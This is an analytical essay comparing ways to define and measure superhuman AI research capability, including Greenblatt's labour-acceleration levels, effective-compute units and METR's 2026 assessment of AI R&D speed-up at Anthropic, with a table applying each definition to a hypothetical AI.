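Thirty thousand experts working for ten years put in 300,000 years of labour. OpenBrain's SAR workforce in April would do that much in about ten weeks, so in AI research alone it might pass this test without being any better than the best human. The 2010 condition makes the test hard to apply to AI research, because the field spent the following decade getting from small neural networks to GPT-3 with better chips every year, and it is hard to say what a large group would have achieved without those chips. No one can run the comparison, so the threshold is as hypothetical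 as a researcher found on one Earth in 10¹⁷.

Genewein and colleagues also consider defining ASI as the point where adding a large group of people to the AI makes virtually no difference. They reject this partly because people would still have to decide which results are worth having. The test is still useful for AI research, and it is practical because a company could take its researchers off a project and see whether progress slowed. Greenblatt interprets the SAR in much the same way. But the test can't distinguish a SIAR from a SAR, because people who add nothing to a SAR's work would also add nothing to a SIAR's.

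### Labour, effective compute and observed speed

Greenblatt (2024), in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, defines capability levels by how much an AI accelerates labour, rather than by ranking researchers. A "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as making its employees work three times faster, assuming the company can spend as much on compute for the AI as it does on salaries. The multiplier combines the AI's speed, cost, quantity and quality. Greenblatt measures labour instead of overall progress so that the level depends less on how scarce compute is. He estimates that a 3x AI would make overall AI progress about 1.6 times faster, and a 10x AI about 3.2 times.

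A reader objected that companies now use AIs to generate training data and grade answers, and that the current way of training reasoning models might not work at all without them. A fairly weak AI could then count as a very large acceleration, because humans could not replace it however fast they worked. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would otherwise do or typically do. The reader answered that this could miss an AI that was mediocre at employees' usual work but so good at mass-producing training environments that it set off an intelligence explosion. Greenblatt had no definition that avoided both problems, though he suggested counting an AI if it met a threshold for either labour or overall progress.

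His scale also becomes vague where the SIAR begins. Above the 10x AI he places TEDAI, which the AI Futures Project adopted as a milestone and spells TED-AI, and then "very generally superhuman" AI. He gives no number for this last level, and he considers labour acceleration a less helpful measure once people are obsolete. He later wished he had included the SAR as its own level, probably below TEDAI, but did not say the same of the SIAR.

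Davidson and Houlden measure the size of an intelligence explosion in years of ordinary progress or factors of ten in effective compute. Before they published, Kokotajlo and Lifland reported that Davidson gave a 50% chance to three years of progress, or three to four factors of ten, happening in the first year after AI research is fully automated. This unit isn't capped at human ability, and a forecaster can estimate its size from past data. But it doesn't show what an AI can do at the end of those three years. Determining whether the AI would be a SIAR requires a rule for converting compute into ability, and under the available rules, the SIAR is anywhere from about 5 to 13 factors of ten above the SAR.

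A year of progress isn't a fixed amount either. Genewein and colleagues calculate their figure of tenfold a year by multiplying 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for investment and 3 for better algorithms, then rounding down. They also cite an estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would raise the figure to more than twentyfold.

Another approach is to measure how fast the company is advancing rather than the AI's ability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the roughly twofold acceleration to AI. Its estimate of the acceleration ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9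 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result also mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. Even so, it is a measurement of something that has happened, and none of the other definitions provides one.

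The episode also shows that even a simple numerical threshold can be hard to apply. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version of the same report, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The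 uncertainty range of 1.1 to 2.9 was too wide to settle whether the true figure was above 2.

An observed speed-up is also a poor measure of how good the AI is. The 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and his colleagues attribute to AI corresponds to roughly a 3x AI by Greenblatt's conversion, although the two figures have different starting points. Greenblatt expected a 3x AI to seem about as smart as a fairly weak junior engineer at Google. The AIs of late 2026 were solving open problems in mathematics, so in some respects they were much more able than the speed-up alone would suggest.

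The definitions disagree most clearly when applied to the same system. Imagine an AI with 14 times the taste of a company's best researcher. It can do all the company's coding, but it works at human speed and understands video poorly, and the company can afford only as many copies as it has researchers.

| Definition | How it classifies this AI |
|---|---|
| SIAR, April 2025 | Not a SIAR, because it lacks the thirtyfold speed and numbers |
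| SIAR, December 2025 | A SIAR, if it stays within the compute budgets |
| Levels of AGI | Superhuman at AI research; its general level depends on other tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues' ASI | Not an ASI, because it is too slow and too weak at video |
| Greenblatt's levels | Probably far above a 10x AI, but not a TEDAI |
| Effective compute | About 4.6 factors of ten above a SAR, at the December model's median rate |
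| Observed speed-up | Up to 46-fold at first, if the staff it replaces had an equal say in choosing experiments |

The company would notice a 46-fold speed-up without testing the AI's research taste. It would have more trouble identifying the cause, because a much less skilled AI might produce a similar speed-up if it ran fast enough and in enough copies.
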